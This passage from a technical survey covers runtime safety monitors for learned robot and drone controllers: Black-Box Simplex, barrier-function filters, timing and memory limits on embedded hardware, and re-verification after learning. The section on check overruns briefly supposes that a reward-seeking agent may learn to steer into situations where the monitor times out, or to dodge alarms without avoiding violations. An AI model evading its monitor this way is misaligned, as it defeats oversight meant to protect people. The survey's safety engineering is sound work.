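Proving that the backup always recovers is hard if the backup is a neural network or solves an optimisation problem at every step. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) remove the need for this proof in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. For each command the learned controller proposes, the backup produces a plan that starts with that command and continues with the commands the backup would issue afterwards. The decision module checks only this plan.

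If the plan passes, the module stores it and executes its first command, which is the one the learned controller chose. If the plan fails, the module continues with the last plan that passed. The table shows an example in which a delivery robot is in a corridor with a trolley ahead.

| Period | New plan | Result of check | Command executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advance, brake, stay stopped | Passes | Advance |
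| 2 | Advance, brake, stay stopped | Passes | Advance |
| 3 | Advance, brake, stay stopped | Fails: too close to the trolley | Brake, from the plan of period 2 |
| 4 | Turn left, brake, stay stopped | Takes too long | Stay stopped, from the plan of period 2 |
| 5 | Turn left, brake, stay stopped | Passes | Turn left |

In period 4, the check overran, but the robot stayed safe because it already had a safe command to execute. The robot loses some progress when a check overruns, but it does not have to act on an unchecked command.

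The safety proof is short. The robot starts with a safe plan. In every period, the decision module either continues the current plan or replaces it with one that has passed the safety check, so the robot always has a safe plan to follow. This holds whatever the two controllers output, as long as the module never accepts an unsafe plan and the model is correct.

A module that rejected every plan would also be sound, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem, about performance. The learned controller keeps full control if its commands always leave a safe plan available, the backup always finds one, and the decision module accepts every safe plan. These conditions are hard to meet, but if they aren't met, the robot is less useful and still safe.

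Each plan must also end in a situation that stays safe indefinitely. A robot on the ground can meet this requirement by staying still, but an aircraft cannot. In the simulation of robots crossing a circle, each plan had to end with the robots on straight courses that never cross. The researchers deliberately weakened both controllers by cutting their calculations short. With twelve robots, the decision module rejected ten plans, and every robot still arrived. No two robots came closer than 1.724 units, just above the minimum of 1.7.

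The check was fast when the robots' equations of motion were linear, which let the software use more efficient shapes than boxes. With seven robots and 28 quantities to track, a laptop computed the reachable sets in about 1.5 milliseconds with sensor errors and 2 milliseconds with disturbances to the motion, well within the 0.3 seconds between commands.

Their other test used simulated F-16s that had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. The backup was a set of neural networks compressed from a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. When three aircraft flew towards the centre of a circle, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. With the decision module, the aircraft stayed at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, the networks alone kept them 5,342 feet apart, far more than necessary. The decision module let them pass at 1,600 feet, so they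 flew straighter courses. With the module, fifteen aircraft also stayed just outside the limit, at 1,500.5 feet.

It is less clear whether the fifteen-aircraft check could run in real time. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so a processor that simulated all fifteen in turn could look only about 7 seconds ahead in the 2 seconds between decisions. A plan has to last until the aircraft are flying apart, and at their simulated speed they needed nearly two minutes to cross the circle. The software would need several processors or a faster simulation. The check also covered only one predicted path for each aircraft and did not allow for wind or sensor errors.

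A stored plan also doesn't correct for errors as the robot executes it, so small errors in speed grow into large errors in position. The decision module has to allow for this growth, so it may reject plans that a backup controller reacting to its sensors could complete safely.

### Altering the command as little as possible

Replacing the learned controller's command with the backup's can change the action more than necessary. A robot going slightly too fast may only need to slow down a little. The system can instead blend the two commands, giving the backup more weight near danger. But the blend can be worse than either command. If the learned controller steers left around a post and the backup steers right, the average may send the robot straight into it.

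A safety filter instead looks for the permitted command closest to the one proposed. Many filters use a control barrier function, written h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region. The filter allows h to shrink, but only at a limited rate:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Far from the edge, h is large and the rule permits fast movement towards the edge, but the permitted rate falls towards zero as the distance shrinks.

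Suppose h is a robot's distance from a wall, and the robot can change its speed immediately. When it moves towards the wall at speed v, the distance shrinks at rate v, so the rule becomes v ≤ αh. With α = 0.5 per second and the wall 2 metres away, the robot may approach at no more than 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 metre per second. If the learned controller outputs 1.6 metres per second, the filter reduces it to 1.0, but it leaves an output of 0.8 unchanged.

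The speed limit falls as the robot gets closer, from 0.5 metres per second at 1 metre to 0.1 metres per second at 20 centimetres. If the robot starts 2 metres away and always travels at the limit, its distance after t seconds is 2 × e^(−0.5t) metres, which gets closer to zero without reaching it. After 2 seconds, the robot is 74 centimetres away.

With a larger α, the filter interferes less but the robot needs stronger brakes. If α = 2, the robot may travel at 2 metres per second when it is 1 metre from the wall, and to obey the rule it must then slow down at 4 metres per second squared. If it can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it cannot carry out the filter's command, and it will hit the wall because it needs 2 metres to stop. To avoid this, an engineer has to build the stopping distance into h, so that the edge of the safe region is the last point at which the robot can still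 stop in time.

For this robot, the filter only has to take the smaller of two numbers. A robot with several motors and several obstacles to avoid has to satisfy many conditions at once, so its filter solves an optimisation problem in every control period, which is a lot of computation for a microcontroller. Hobbs and colleagues note that such filters generally need more computing power than a switch between controllers.

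Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, raise further objections. For some kinds of motion, the optimisation problem has no simple shape, so the solver's running time is hard to bound. Limits on the motors can conflict with the safety conditions and leave no permitted command. Finding a valid h for a complicated robot with limited motors is still an open problem.

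The two groups seem to disagree about whether filters produce smooth motion. Hobbs and colleagues consider filters smoother than switching because the filter's correction grows gradually. Jäger and colleagues list rapid jumps in the command as a weakness of filters, because small fluctuations near the edge can turn a safety condition on and off repeatedly. Both can be right, since a filter that is smooth in theory may still react to every fluctuation in a noisy distance measurement.

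### Certifying recoveries before the robot drives

Jäger and colleagues also switch to a backup controller, and they do most of the calculation before the robot sets off. Their wheeled robot follows a path along a pavement and must stay within 1 metre of the path. The backup is a standard path follower that aims for a point ahead on the path and slows down in bends. The state has only two quantities: the robot's distance from the path and the difference between its heading and the path's direction.

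Offline, the software first finds a small region around perfect tracking in which the backup always reduces the error, however sharply the path bends within the allowed range. It then divides the rest of the state space into cells and the possible bends into narrow ranges. For each combination of cell and range, it computes the reachable set under the backup. A cell passes if the whole set stays within 1 metre of the path and enters the small region within 3.5 seconds. If a cell fails, the software splits it and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

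The software describes the sets' curved shapes with polynomials and adds a small interval for the remaining error, so the sets grow more slowly than boxes would. This computation is too slow for most control loops but acceptable offline. Certifying one configuration of the backup took about 100 minutes on a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory. The researchers compared 24 configurations, which would take about 40 hours if all took equally long. They selected two, with target speeds of 1 and 1.5 metres per second. The slower one had more certified cells.

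During operation, the decision module predicts the state that the learned controller's command would lead to. It also estimates how sharply the path will bend during a recovery, and finds the cells that passed for every range of bends in that estimate. If the predicted state lies in one of these cells for either backup, the module allows the command. This check is less conservative than one that uses a single region for all paths, because on a gentle bend the robot can use cells that would be unsafe on a sharp one.

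Two backups also give the learned controller more freedom than one. A command has to pass the check for only one of them, and during a recovery the module can change to the other backup if that one would finish sooner. In simulations that matched the model, the learned controller's stand-in drifted an average of 0.44 metres from the path before the module switched to a backup when it had two available, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres when it had only one or the other.

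### From the model to the real robot

In those simulations, predicting one control period (50 milliseconds) ahead was enough. Jäger and colleagues used a path follower in place of the learned controller and reversed its steering for 3 seconds in each run. Across 1,000 runs in each of four set-ups, the robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres from the path.

The real robot behaved very differently. The researchers drove it around circles of three sizes with either backup controller or both, and again injected steering faults. With a one-step prediction, the robot strayed as far as 11.4 metres from the path. The researchers then lengthened the prediction, which assumes that the robot holds the proposed command throughout.

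| Prediction | Time ahead | Backup interventions | Violations of the 1-metre limit | Largest deviation in each test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 5.40–11.44 m |
| 5 steps | 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 1.32–2.31 m |
| 10 steps | 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 0.62–1.11 m |
| 15 steps | 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.42–0.68 m |

*Totals over three choices of backup and three circles, calculated from the results of Jäger and colleagues.*

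Only a 15-step prediction removed all the violations. In the model, the robot adopts a new speed and turn rate immediately, whereas a real robot takes time to respond and its wheels slip. Predicting further ahead makes the module switch to the backup controller earlier, which leaves a margin for these effects even though the model doesn't include them.

The number 15 came from driving tests, so the offline proof does not cover it. Zero violations in 70 interventions is encouraging but compatible with a true violation rate of about 4 per cent. Jäger and colleagues propose including wheel slip, delays and acceleration limits in the offline calculation, which could replace the tuning with a proof.

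They also tested a neural network that had learned from a person driving the robot. In three runs on an outdoor track, the backup intervened once per run on average, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path. The researchers left out interventions at the start and end of the track, which they attribute to discontinuities in the path. They predicted 12 steps ahead in this test, although on the circles only the 15-step prediction had removed all the violations. Three runs are too few to show that 12 steps are enough.

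The timing results are stronger. Over 81,749 decisions on the real robot, the module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the 50-millisecond control period. The researchers have not yet established why the slowest decision took nearly 150 times as long as the average, and a longer test could produce a slower one. The robot also carried an Intel Core i7 processor, which is far more powerful than the microcontrollers in many small robots.

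### Proofs in advance or on demand

Jäger and colleagues argue that computing proofs on demand risks missing deadlines on embedded computers, while older offline methods reject too many safe commands. Their design largely avoids this tradeoff for a robot with two state variables. Its average decision took well under a hundredth of the time that Musau and colleagues needed for a check on the Jetson, although the comparison is rough because the processors and tasks differed.

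The offline certificate shows that the robot will return to its path without straying more than a metre from it. It does not show that the path is clear, so the robot could still hit a parked bicycle while following it. Musau and colleagues' check accounts for the current positions of obstacles and other cars, which can't be known in advance. A robot driving among people needs a check of this kind as it moves.

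Like other action checks, these two remain valid when the learned controller changes, but a change to the robot can invalidate them. If a heavier load lengthens the braking distance, an online check can use new values in the next control period. Unless the offline calculation already covered that load, it has to run again, which takes 100 minutes for each backup configuration. Covering more loads, speeds or surfaces in advance means certifying more combinations, and Jäger and colleagues have not yet tested the method on systems with more state variables.

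An online proof is no more reliable than an offline one if both use the same faulty equations. Proving online does make it easier to widen the uncertainty after a surprise, but Musau and colleagues' results show how quickly wider uncertainty can trigger a switch from the learned controller to the backup controller.

For a robot with a fixed backup controller and only a few state variables, the offline method looks like the better way to certify recoveries. The robot can then reserve its online computation for moving obstacles and, as in Black-Box Simplex, store a checked plan in case that computation doesn't finish in time. Mehmood and colleagues mention earlier Simplex designs that combined offline analysis with online reachability, but they considered reachability still intractable for large nonlinear systems. For their fifteen-aircraft example, which has 240 state variables, they checked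 simulated paths instead.

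## Time, memory and energy limits on embedded hardware

A check has to finish in every control period, so designers need to know its worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long it can take on given hardware. The average time is a poor guide to this bound. On Musau and colleagues' racing car, one check took little more than half of its 10-millisecond allowance on average but still missed some deadlines.

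Computations also tend to take longer in difficult situations. *Embedded Safe Reactive Navigation for Multirotors Systems using Control Barrier Functions* (Misyats, Harms and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety filter to PX4, an open-source program for flying drones. The simple version takes longer as the depth camera detects more obstacle points, from 50 microseconds for 25 points to 400 microseconds for 200. A fuller version also discourages the drone from moving out of the camera's field of view. It took 2 milliseconds on average and up to 2.5 when the drone could not keep to this viewing rule. Both versions fit into the position controller's 10-millisecond period. The designers also capped the number of points, at 100 in their flights, to limit the computation in cluttered rooms.

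### Why the worst case is hard to find

Engineers can time a program over many runs, but the longest time they observe is not an upper bound. Jäger and colleagues timed 81,749 decisions. If those decisions were independent, up to about one in 27,000 could still take longer than the slowest recorded, at 95 per cent confidence. At 20 decisions a second, that would be one every 23 minutes on average.

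The alternative is static analysis, in which a tool finds the longest path through the program and adds up the longest time each instruction could take on a model of the processor. The total is a true upper bound if the model is right, but it can be several times longer than any real run, and engineers have to reserve all of that time.

One reason for the gap is the cache, a small, fast memory where a processor keeps recently used data. Suppose reading a value takes 2 nanoseconds from the cache and 100 from main memory. A check that reads 20,000 values then spends 0.04 milliseconds on reading if they are all in the cache and 2 milliseconds if none are. The reading time depends on what ran before the check. For example, image processing may have filled the cache with its own data.

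Processor cores usually share one main memory, and on Nvidia's Jetson boards the graphics processor shares it too. Memory traffic from other processors can therefore slow a check even if it has a core to itself. An agent that learns on board adds traffic during training that may have been absent when the engineers timed the check.

An ordinary operating system can also pause the check to run something else. A real-time operating system lets an urgent task interrupt less urgent ones within a known time, but it does not make the check itself any shorter. Iterative solvers take varying amounts of time because they repeat a calculation until the answer is accurate enough, and the number of repetitions depends on the situation.

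Small neural networks take almost the same time for every decision. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for forty policies run under a real-time operating system on a microcontroller, a single chip that combines a processor with a small memory. The average time per decision ranged from 10 to 259 microseconds, depending on the network. For any one network, the standard deviation over 1,000 runs was less than 25 nanoseconds, because the processor carries out the same operations whatever the input. These measurements suggest that large delays are unlikely, but they don't prove an upper bound on decision time.

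Even a predictable check can miss its deadline if other work takes the time. Casimiro, Gouveia and Rufino, in *Enforcing Timeliness and Safety in Mission-Critical Systems*, describe a safety kernel, a small trusted program that receives messages from the rest of a vehicle and evaluates its safety rules once per period. Its timing condition is

maximum messages × worst time per message + worst time for the rules ≤ period

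Suppose a check must finish within a 10-millisecond period, and it spends 6 milliseconds on the rules and 0.05 milliseconds on each message. With 40 messages, it takes 8 milliseconds and finishes on time. If a faulty sensor sends 100 messages, it takes 11 milliseconds and finishes late. Casimiro and colleagues therefore add a hardware counter that starts each period at the maximum number of messages allowed, counts down as messages arrive, and raises an alarm if it drops below zero.

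### When a check overruns

Engineers have to decide in advance what the agent does if no verdict arrives in time. It can repeat the last approved command, switch to the backup controller or execute the new command unchecked.

Repeating the last command works for short delays. Misyats and colleagues' drone flew at up to 2.75 metres per second, so it covered less than 3 centimetres in one control period. At that speed, ten overruns in a row would take it 28 centimetres further. The monitor can allow for a single overrun by checking that each command is safe for two periods instead of one, but it then rejects more commands.

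The backup controller is the better choice for longer delays if it can still recover from wherever the robot is by then. Mehmood and colleagues' stored plans meet this condition because the robot always has a checked sequence of commands ready. Switching to the backup also takes time, so a timer has to stop the check before the control period ends. With a 10-millisecond period, for example, the software could stop the check after 9 milliseconds and issue the next command of the stored plan.

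Executing the command unchecked keeps the robot moving but gives up the guarantee for that period. If crowded scenes cause most overruns, that is where the agent will mainly act unchecked. An agent that earns more reward when the monitor does not interfere may also learn to enter situations in which the check runs out of time more often, just as it may learn to avoid alarms without avoiding violations.

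Casimiro and colleagues add a less drastic response. Their kernel gives each function several levels of service and lowers the level if inputs arrive late. If a car's camera results are late, for example, the car could detect obstacles with a simple distance sensor instead and leave a larger gap to the vehicle ahead. To avoid switching back and forth, the kernel reclassifies an input only after a set number of late or punctual results in a row.

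A delay in the kernel is more serious than a delay in a camera. Casimiro and colleagues warn that designers usually have not foreseen kernel delays, so there is no guarantee of a suitable response. They mention the first Moon landing, when the computer repeatedly reported overload and the crew rightly continued the descent.

### Microcontrollers, GPU boards and industrial PCs

Researchers use "embedded" to describe very different computers. *TinyMPC* (Alavilli, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) lists the processors of eight small robots, from a chip with 128 bytes of working memory to the three Jetson boards in a four-legged robot. The table compares two of these examples with a processor Intel sells for industrial PCs.

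| | Microcontroller | Embedded GPU board | Industrial PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | STM32F405 | Nvidia Jetson Nano | Intel Core i7-9700TE |
| Processor | 1 core, 168 MHz | 4 cores, 1.43 GHz, and a 128-core GPU | 8 cores, 1.8 GHz or more |
| Working memory | 192 kB | 4 GB | Up to 128 GB |
| Power | 0.15 W | 5–10 W | 35 W for the processor |

The checks that have run on microcontrollers are small or highly specialised, including Carwehl and colleagues' automata, Filieri and colleagues' one-line formula for a radio protocol, and the predictive filter described below. Musau and colleagues computed reachable sets on a Jetson TX2, which belongs to the middle column. Jäger and colleagues' robot carried a Core i7, and many other timings in this field come from laptops and servers.

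A robot's size is therefore a poor guide to the computer that checks it. In *Distributionally Robust Acceleration Control Barrier Filter for Efficient UAV Obstacle Avoidance* (2025), a Crazyflie, a 27-gram drone with an STM32F405 microcontroller on board, avoided obstacles while a Linux computer on the ground ran the filter in MATLAB and radioed new targets to the drone 100 times a second. Results like this show that the filter works on a real aircraft, but not that the aircraft's onboard computer could run it.

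Small computers such as the Raspberry Pi fall between microcontrollers and GPU boards, and they can greatly reduce checking time. Casimiro and colleagues built a LEON3, a processor design common in European spacecraft, on a reprogrammable chip, and their kernel took 6 milliseconds to evaluate 100 simple rules on it. On a Raspberry Pi with a 700 MHz processor, the kernel took 0.3 milliseconds. Both figures are averages over 100 runs.

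### Monitors with fixed memory

A monitor that stores every event will eventually fill a microcontroller's memory. Some monitoring languages, such as RTLola, prevent this by accepting a rule only if a tool can calculate its memory use before deployment. RTLola treats sensor readings as streams and computes new streams from them, such as "average speed over the last three seconds" (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020, *FPGA Stream-Monitoring of Real-time Properties*).

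Such an average is difficult to compute because nobody knows how many readings will arrive in three seconds. RTLola solves this by computing the average at a fixed rate, here once a second. Readings from the same second then enter and leave the calculation together, so the monitor needs only their sum and count. Suppose it receives speeds of 10.0 and 10.1 in the first second, none in the second and 9.9 in the third.

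| | Second 1 | Second 2 | Second 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of speeds | 20.1 | 0 | 9.9 | 30.0 |
| Number of readings | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The average is 30.0 / 3 = 10.0. The monitor stores six numbers however many readings the sensor sends. The method also works for sums, counts, minimums, maximums and integrals. It does not work for an exact median, because a fixed-size summary of each second does not hold enough information to compute the median across several seconds.

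Memory use is simpler to calculate for rules that look back a set number of values. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) explains that the tool multiplies the largest number of values any rule looks back in a stream by the size of one value. A rule that compares the present speed with the speed ten readings ago must store ten 4-byte values, or 40 bytes. Copilot, a monitoring language that NASA has supported, also generates programs with fixed memory use.

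Although a memory bound holds on any computer, a time bound depends on the processor, so RTLola's analysis gives only a preliminary estimate of the running time until the engineers specify the hardware.

### Monitors on separate hardware

Engineers can give the monitor its own circuit so that it doesn't compete with the agent for resources. They often use an FPGA, a chip whose circuits they can rewire after manufacture. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) recommends this for autonomous aircraft because the monitor then shares neither processor time nor memory with the control software. According to *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018), another monitoring system, R2U2, fits on an FPGA already present in a standard unmanned aircraft and reads sensor values from the system's data bus without writing to it.

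Baumeister and colleagues translated RTLola rules into circuits on an FPGA. Their drone monitor checks how often GPS readings arrive, compares two measurements of speed and detects hovering. It took 4.28 microseconds per event on average. An FPGA can evaluate independent rules at the same time. With 512 such rules, the monitor responded within 3.77 microseconds, compared with 43.83 when the researchers made it evaluate the rules one after another. At the highest event rate, the one-by-one version lost 89 per cent of the data, while the parallel version kept up.

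The amount of chip space a monitor needs depends on the rules it checks. In *Heterogeneous Runtime Verification of Safety Critical Cyber Physical Systems* (2020), the monitor for one property used 319 of the 17,600 lookup tables (the basic logic elements) on a small FPGA, less than 2 per cent. Baumeister and colleagues' drone monitor used 3,685, about 21 per cent, on the same model of chip, partly because it calculates distances and integrals. Their prototype handled only whole numbers, and they had simplified the rules for the tests.

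The drone monitor's FPGA drew 1.62 watts while processing and 0.121 watts while idle. Its idle power was almost as much as the STM32F405 uses in operation. A battery holding 2,400 joules, about as much as a coin cell, could power the idle FPGA for five and a half hours, or the microcontroller that ran Cao and colleagues' smallest policy, at 0.69 milliwatts, for 40 days.

An FPGA monitor can also be slow to update. *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* (2026) notes that reconfiguring the chip may mean rewriting hundreds of thousands of lookup tables, and that the connection between an FPGA and a processor is slow even when both are on one chip. The paper proposes a monitor that can take new rules during operation and checks only traffic on the system bus, which reduces the data it has to receive. Such a monitor cannot check values that never leave the processor,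 including most of what happens inside a neural network.

Access to the bus is another obstacle. Casimiro and colleagues could attach their hardware observer to the LEON3 because they had built that processor on an FPGA, but the Raspberry Pi's chip lacked the tracing circuits the observer needs. So only the LEON3, the slower of their two platforms, could check the kernel's timing without adding instructions to its software.

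Designers can instead move the policy to separate hardware and leave the trusted functions where they are. In *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026), a Crazyflie drone carried a second board with a neural accelerator for the policy, while its own processor kept it stable. This leaves the drone's processor free for checks, but the link between the boards, which carries 115,200 bits a second, adds a delay. Sending the policy its four non-visual inputs and returning its two outputs would take about 2 milliseconds if each number occupies 4 bytes.

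The researchers converted the network to 8-bit numbers to run it on the accelerator and found no measurable loss of performance in tests. Cao and colleagues warn that compressing a policy in this way invalidates any guarantee established for the original policy. Compression does not affect a check on each action.

### Monitoring only part of the time

If a monitor still uses too much time, memory or energy, engineers can run it less often. *Tigris* (2021) explains that checking a sample of events keeps the overhead within a limit but suits only purposes that tolerate some data loss. *Software Runtime Monitoring with Adaptive Sampling Rate to Collect Representative Samples* (2023) describes a process that changes the sampling rate during operation and uses statistical tests to decide when the sample represents the full set of events.

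Another method fixes the monitoring overhead in advance and lets coverage vary. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (2013) describes software that switches a monitor on and off so that monitoring uses as much of a fixed time budget as possible without exceeding it. The monitor misses events while it is off, which makes its verdicts uncertain. In the earlier low-battery example, a monitor that was off when the warning arrived would still record the robot as free to take a new task.

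A monitor that checks only a sample of control periods is more likely to miss short violations than long ones. If it examines a random 10 per cent of periods, it will miss nine out of ten violations that last for one period, but the chance of missing a sensor fault that lasts for 50 periods is only 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5 per cent. Sampling works less well for rules that relate two events, because a monitor that samples a request and its reply independently at this rate will examine both only 1 per cent of the time.

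These figures assume that violations are unrelated to the sampling. A monitor that switches off when the processor is busy will miss more violations than the figures suggest if overload also causes violations. Partial monitoring is useful for finding slow sensor drift or a component that keeps failing, but it cannot protect against a single dangerous command, because every command it skips reaches the motors unchecked.

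### Optimisation on a microcontroller

Until recently, the optimisation problems behind many safety filters were too demanding for a drone's microcontroller. TinyMPC made them practical for some drones. It implements model-predictive control, which plans commands for several future steps, executes the first and then plans again. When used as a filter, it looks for the plan within the safety limits that is closest to the learned controller's proposed commands.

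TinyMPC repeats three steps:

1. It computes the best plan that follows the drone's equations of motion, without enforcing the limits.
2. It makes a copy of the plan and moves every value that exceeds a limit to the nearest permitted value.
3. It increases the penalty for differences between the plan and the copy.

The software stops when the two nearly agree. The first step is normally the slowest, because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of state variables. TinyMPC uses one fixed, linear model of the drone, so engineers can do the hardest matrix calculations before the flight. The computation left for the flight grows only with the square of that number. Alavilli and colleagues ran TinyMPC on a Crazyflie drone 500 times a second, while OSQP, a widely used general solver, did not fit into the drone's memory.

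*Code Generation and Conic Constraints for Model-Predictive Control on Microcontrollers with Conic-TinyMPC* (Mahajan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) extends the TinyMPC solver to more kinds of constraints and tests it as a safety filter. On an STM32F405, the extended solver was up to 20.4 times faster per iteration than OSQP. OSQP exceeded 128 kilobytes of memory when planning 32 steps ahead, while the extended solver could plan 100 steps ahead within that limit. In a flight test, a simple controller commanded a Crazyflie drone to move back and forth by 1.2 metres in each direction, and the filter kept it within 0.6 metres. The drone stopped at the boundary and hovered until its target came back inside.

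A solver with a deadline may have to stop before the plan and the copy agree. Mahajan and colleagues measured the effect of stopping early on a simulated rocket landing. They used a 600 MHz microcontroller and compared the solver with two others.

| Solver | 1,000 ms allowed | 20 ms | 10 ms | 2 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECOS | 0.00 | 132.63 | 1,757.00 | No result |
| SCS | 2.04 | 5.48 | 10.59 | 22.84 |
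| Conic-TinyMPC | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.43 |

*Total amount by which the commands exceeded their limits, from Mahajan and colleagues.*

When limited to 2 milliseconds, even the fastest solver returned commands that clearly broke the limits. Repeated refinement of reachable sets avoids this problem because each completed pass produces a valid proof. A filter that stops early should check whether its plan obeys the limits, which takes only a few comparisons, and use the backup controller if the plan breaks them.

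Mahajan and colleagues converted each time allowance in the table into a maximum number of iterations using the average time per iteration, so the allowances are also not worst-case bounds. A strict design would use the longest time one iteration can take. That time is easier to find for TinyMPC than for most solvers, because TinyMPC does no matrix inversion during flight and never allocates extra memory.

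The fixed linear model limits what the solver can control. For the Crazyflie, the model is accurate only near a level hover. *NMPCM* (2025) adapts the method to nonlinear models on microcontrollers, but each solution is then harder to compute.

### A time, memory and energy budget

Mahajan and colleagues flew a Crazyflie with a predictive filter and state estimation running on its STM32F405. The control period was 20 milliseconds, and the filter ran at most 20 iterations per period. The drone used a simple controller. A learned policy running on the same processor would have to share those 20 milliseconds with the filter and state estimation.

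The policy in the budget is the largest of Cao and colleagues' drone networks without an added linear controller. It took 256 microseconds on a 128 MHz chip, or about 0.2 milliseconds at 168 MHz if both chips need the same number of clock cycles. This is plausible for a flight controller, since in *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025), a network with about twice as many weights took 0.09 milliseconds on such a board, or 0.14 milliseconds including preparing its inputs and outputs.

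None of these papers times the state estimator separately, so the budget uses a calculated figure. A Kalman filter, a standard estimator, predicts a state with 12 variables by multiplying two pairs of 12 × 12 matrices, which requires 3,456 multiplications. Cao and colleagues' policy needed 21 clock cycles per multiplication. At that rate, the filter's multiplications would take 0.44 milliseconds, or 0.5 with an allowance for the smaller steps. Estimating position from camera images would take far longer. The budget also reserves half the period for stabilisation, radio and other tasks.

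| Task | Time | Working memory | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 0.2 ms | 0.3 kB | 0.03 mJ |
| State estimation | 0.5 ms | About 2 kB | 0.08 mJ |
| Other tasks | 10 ms | The remainder | 1.5 mJ |
| Safety filter | 9.3 ms available | Less than 128 kB | Up to 1.4 mJ |
| Total | 20 ms | 192 kB | 3.0 mJ |

*Energy is time multiplied by the processor's 0.15 watts. The policy also needs 7.1 kB of flash memory for its weights.*

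The filter can use 0.47 milliseconds for each of its 20 iterations. Mahajan and colleagues' flights suggest that this is realistic, but they report no worst-case time, so there is no guarantee that every check would finish. If a longer analysis found that an iteration could take 0.6 milliseconds, the engineer would have to reduce the limit to 15 iterations, and the filter would hand over to the backup more often.

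The policy takes 1 per cent of the period, and the filter may take nearly half, so on hardware of this size the check, not the neural network, limits how fast the control loop can run. The energy figures are less certain than the times. Cao and colleagues measured 3.6 microjoules per decision for the same policy on their newer chip, about an eighth of the value in the table. Neither Mahajan and colleagues nor Misyats and colleagues report how much energy their filters use.

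That gap matters little for a drone, because the motors use most of the power. Cao and colleagues estimate that their most demanding policy uses about 0.01 per cent of a small drone's power budget. But for a sensor node that has to last for months, the energy per check may determine whether it can have a monitor at all.

An agent that adapts in flight can check its actions and its adaptations at different rates. In *Multitask Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Attitude Stabilization and Tracking using Graph Policy* (2025), a drone's flight controller ran the policy about 400 times a second and a separate adaptation module 4 times a second. A check on each action would have to fit within 2.5 milliseconds, along with the controller's other work, while a check on each adaptation could take up to 250 milliseconds.

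## Verifying a policy again after it has learned

A proof about a policy holds only until the policy changes. If an agent keeps learning, a verifier has to check each new version before the next update makes the result out of date. How long this takes depends on the form of the policy and on how much of it each update changes.

In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon (2000) studied a favourable case in which the policy is a small automaton and each update edits one part of it. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not harm a human. That rule is too general to test, so Gordon's agents check narrower properties, such as "never delete a user's file".

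### Learning as edits to a plan

In Gordon's main example, a lander on another planet works with two rovers. The far rover collects samples and hands them to an intermediary rover, which delivers them to the lander. The lander can receive samples, pause, or transmit data to Earth. Each machine follows a plan, an automaton with two or three states. Every transition has a condition listing the combinations of the machines' actions that trigger it.

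The plans must satisfy invariance properties, such as "the intermediary never delivers while the lander is transmitting", and response properties, which require that a trigger is eventually followed by a response. For example, whenever the far rover delivers, the lander must eventually receive.

A model checker verifies the plans before the mission. If a part breaks or the surroundings change later, the machines adapt by evolutionary learning, in which the software makes a small random edit to a plan and keeps the edit if the plan scores better. The machine with the most computing power then verifies the plans again. If an edit fails verification, the learner tries a different one or repairs the plan.

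The learner can make four basic edits: delete a transition, narrow a transition's condition so that fewer actions trigger it, add a transition, or widen a transition's condition.

### Which edits need a new check

A plan satisfies a property if every sequence of actions it allows satisfies that property. Deleting or narrowing a transition cannot add sequences, so any property that held before still holds. If the lander's transmitter breaks, the learner can delete the "transmit" action without verifying the plan again.

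Deleting a transition preserves a response property even if the transition led from the trigger to the response. The deletion removes every sequence that used the transition, and the remaining sequences all satisfied the property before the edit.

The result covers only sequences that continue forever, so the learner must not leave the agent in a state with no next step. A plan that allows no sequences satisfies every property, and Gordon left an efficient test for such useless plans to later work. The result also does not apply to the probabilities in a Markov chain. In the earlier message example, removing the option to retry lowers the chance of delivery from 0.978 to 0.9, which violates the 97 per cent requirement.

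Adding or widening a transition can create sequences that nobody has checked. The new action may be forbidden, or it may let the agent postpone a response forever. Suppose a robot must eventually deliver every item it picks up, and each pick-up takes it to a state where it has to drive to the depot. If an edit lets it return to the shelf instead, it can keep picking up items without ever delivering one.

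The learner can also move a condition from one transition to another. The table shows when Gordon's proofs make a new check unnecessary.

| Edit | Invariance, single plan | Response, single plan | Several plans combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete or narrow a transition | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Move a condition to an existing transition from the same state, or to a loop back to that state | Safe | Needs a check | Needs a check |
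| Add or widen a transition | Needs a check | Needs a check | Needs a check |

The last column differs because agents react to one another. Suppose the learner redirects the lander's transition from transmitting to receiving so that the lander stays in the transmitting state. In the lander's own plan, this is safe for invariance properties because the lander cannot do anything it could not do before. In the joint plan, however, the intermediary can now reach its delivering state, where it can only deliver, while the lander is still transmitting. It may therefore deliver during a transmission, which the invariance property forbids.

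Gordon gives a 1991 power shortage in New York as an example of a local adaptation with wide effects. By this account, the telephone company AT&T connected its own generators to the local grid to help. The grid overloaded, AT&T lost its own power, and the failure spread through the communications network until air travel stopped across the country.

### Searching only what the edit affects

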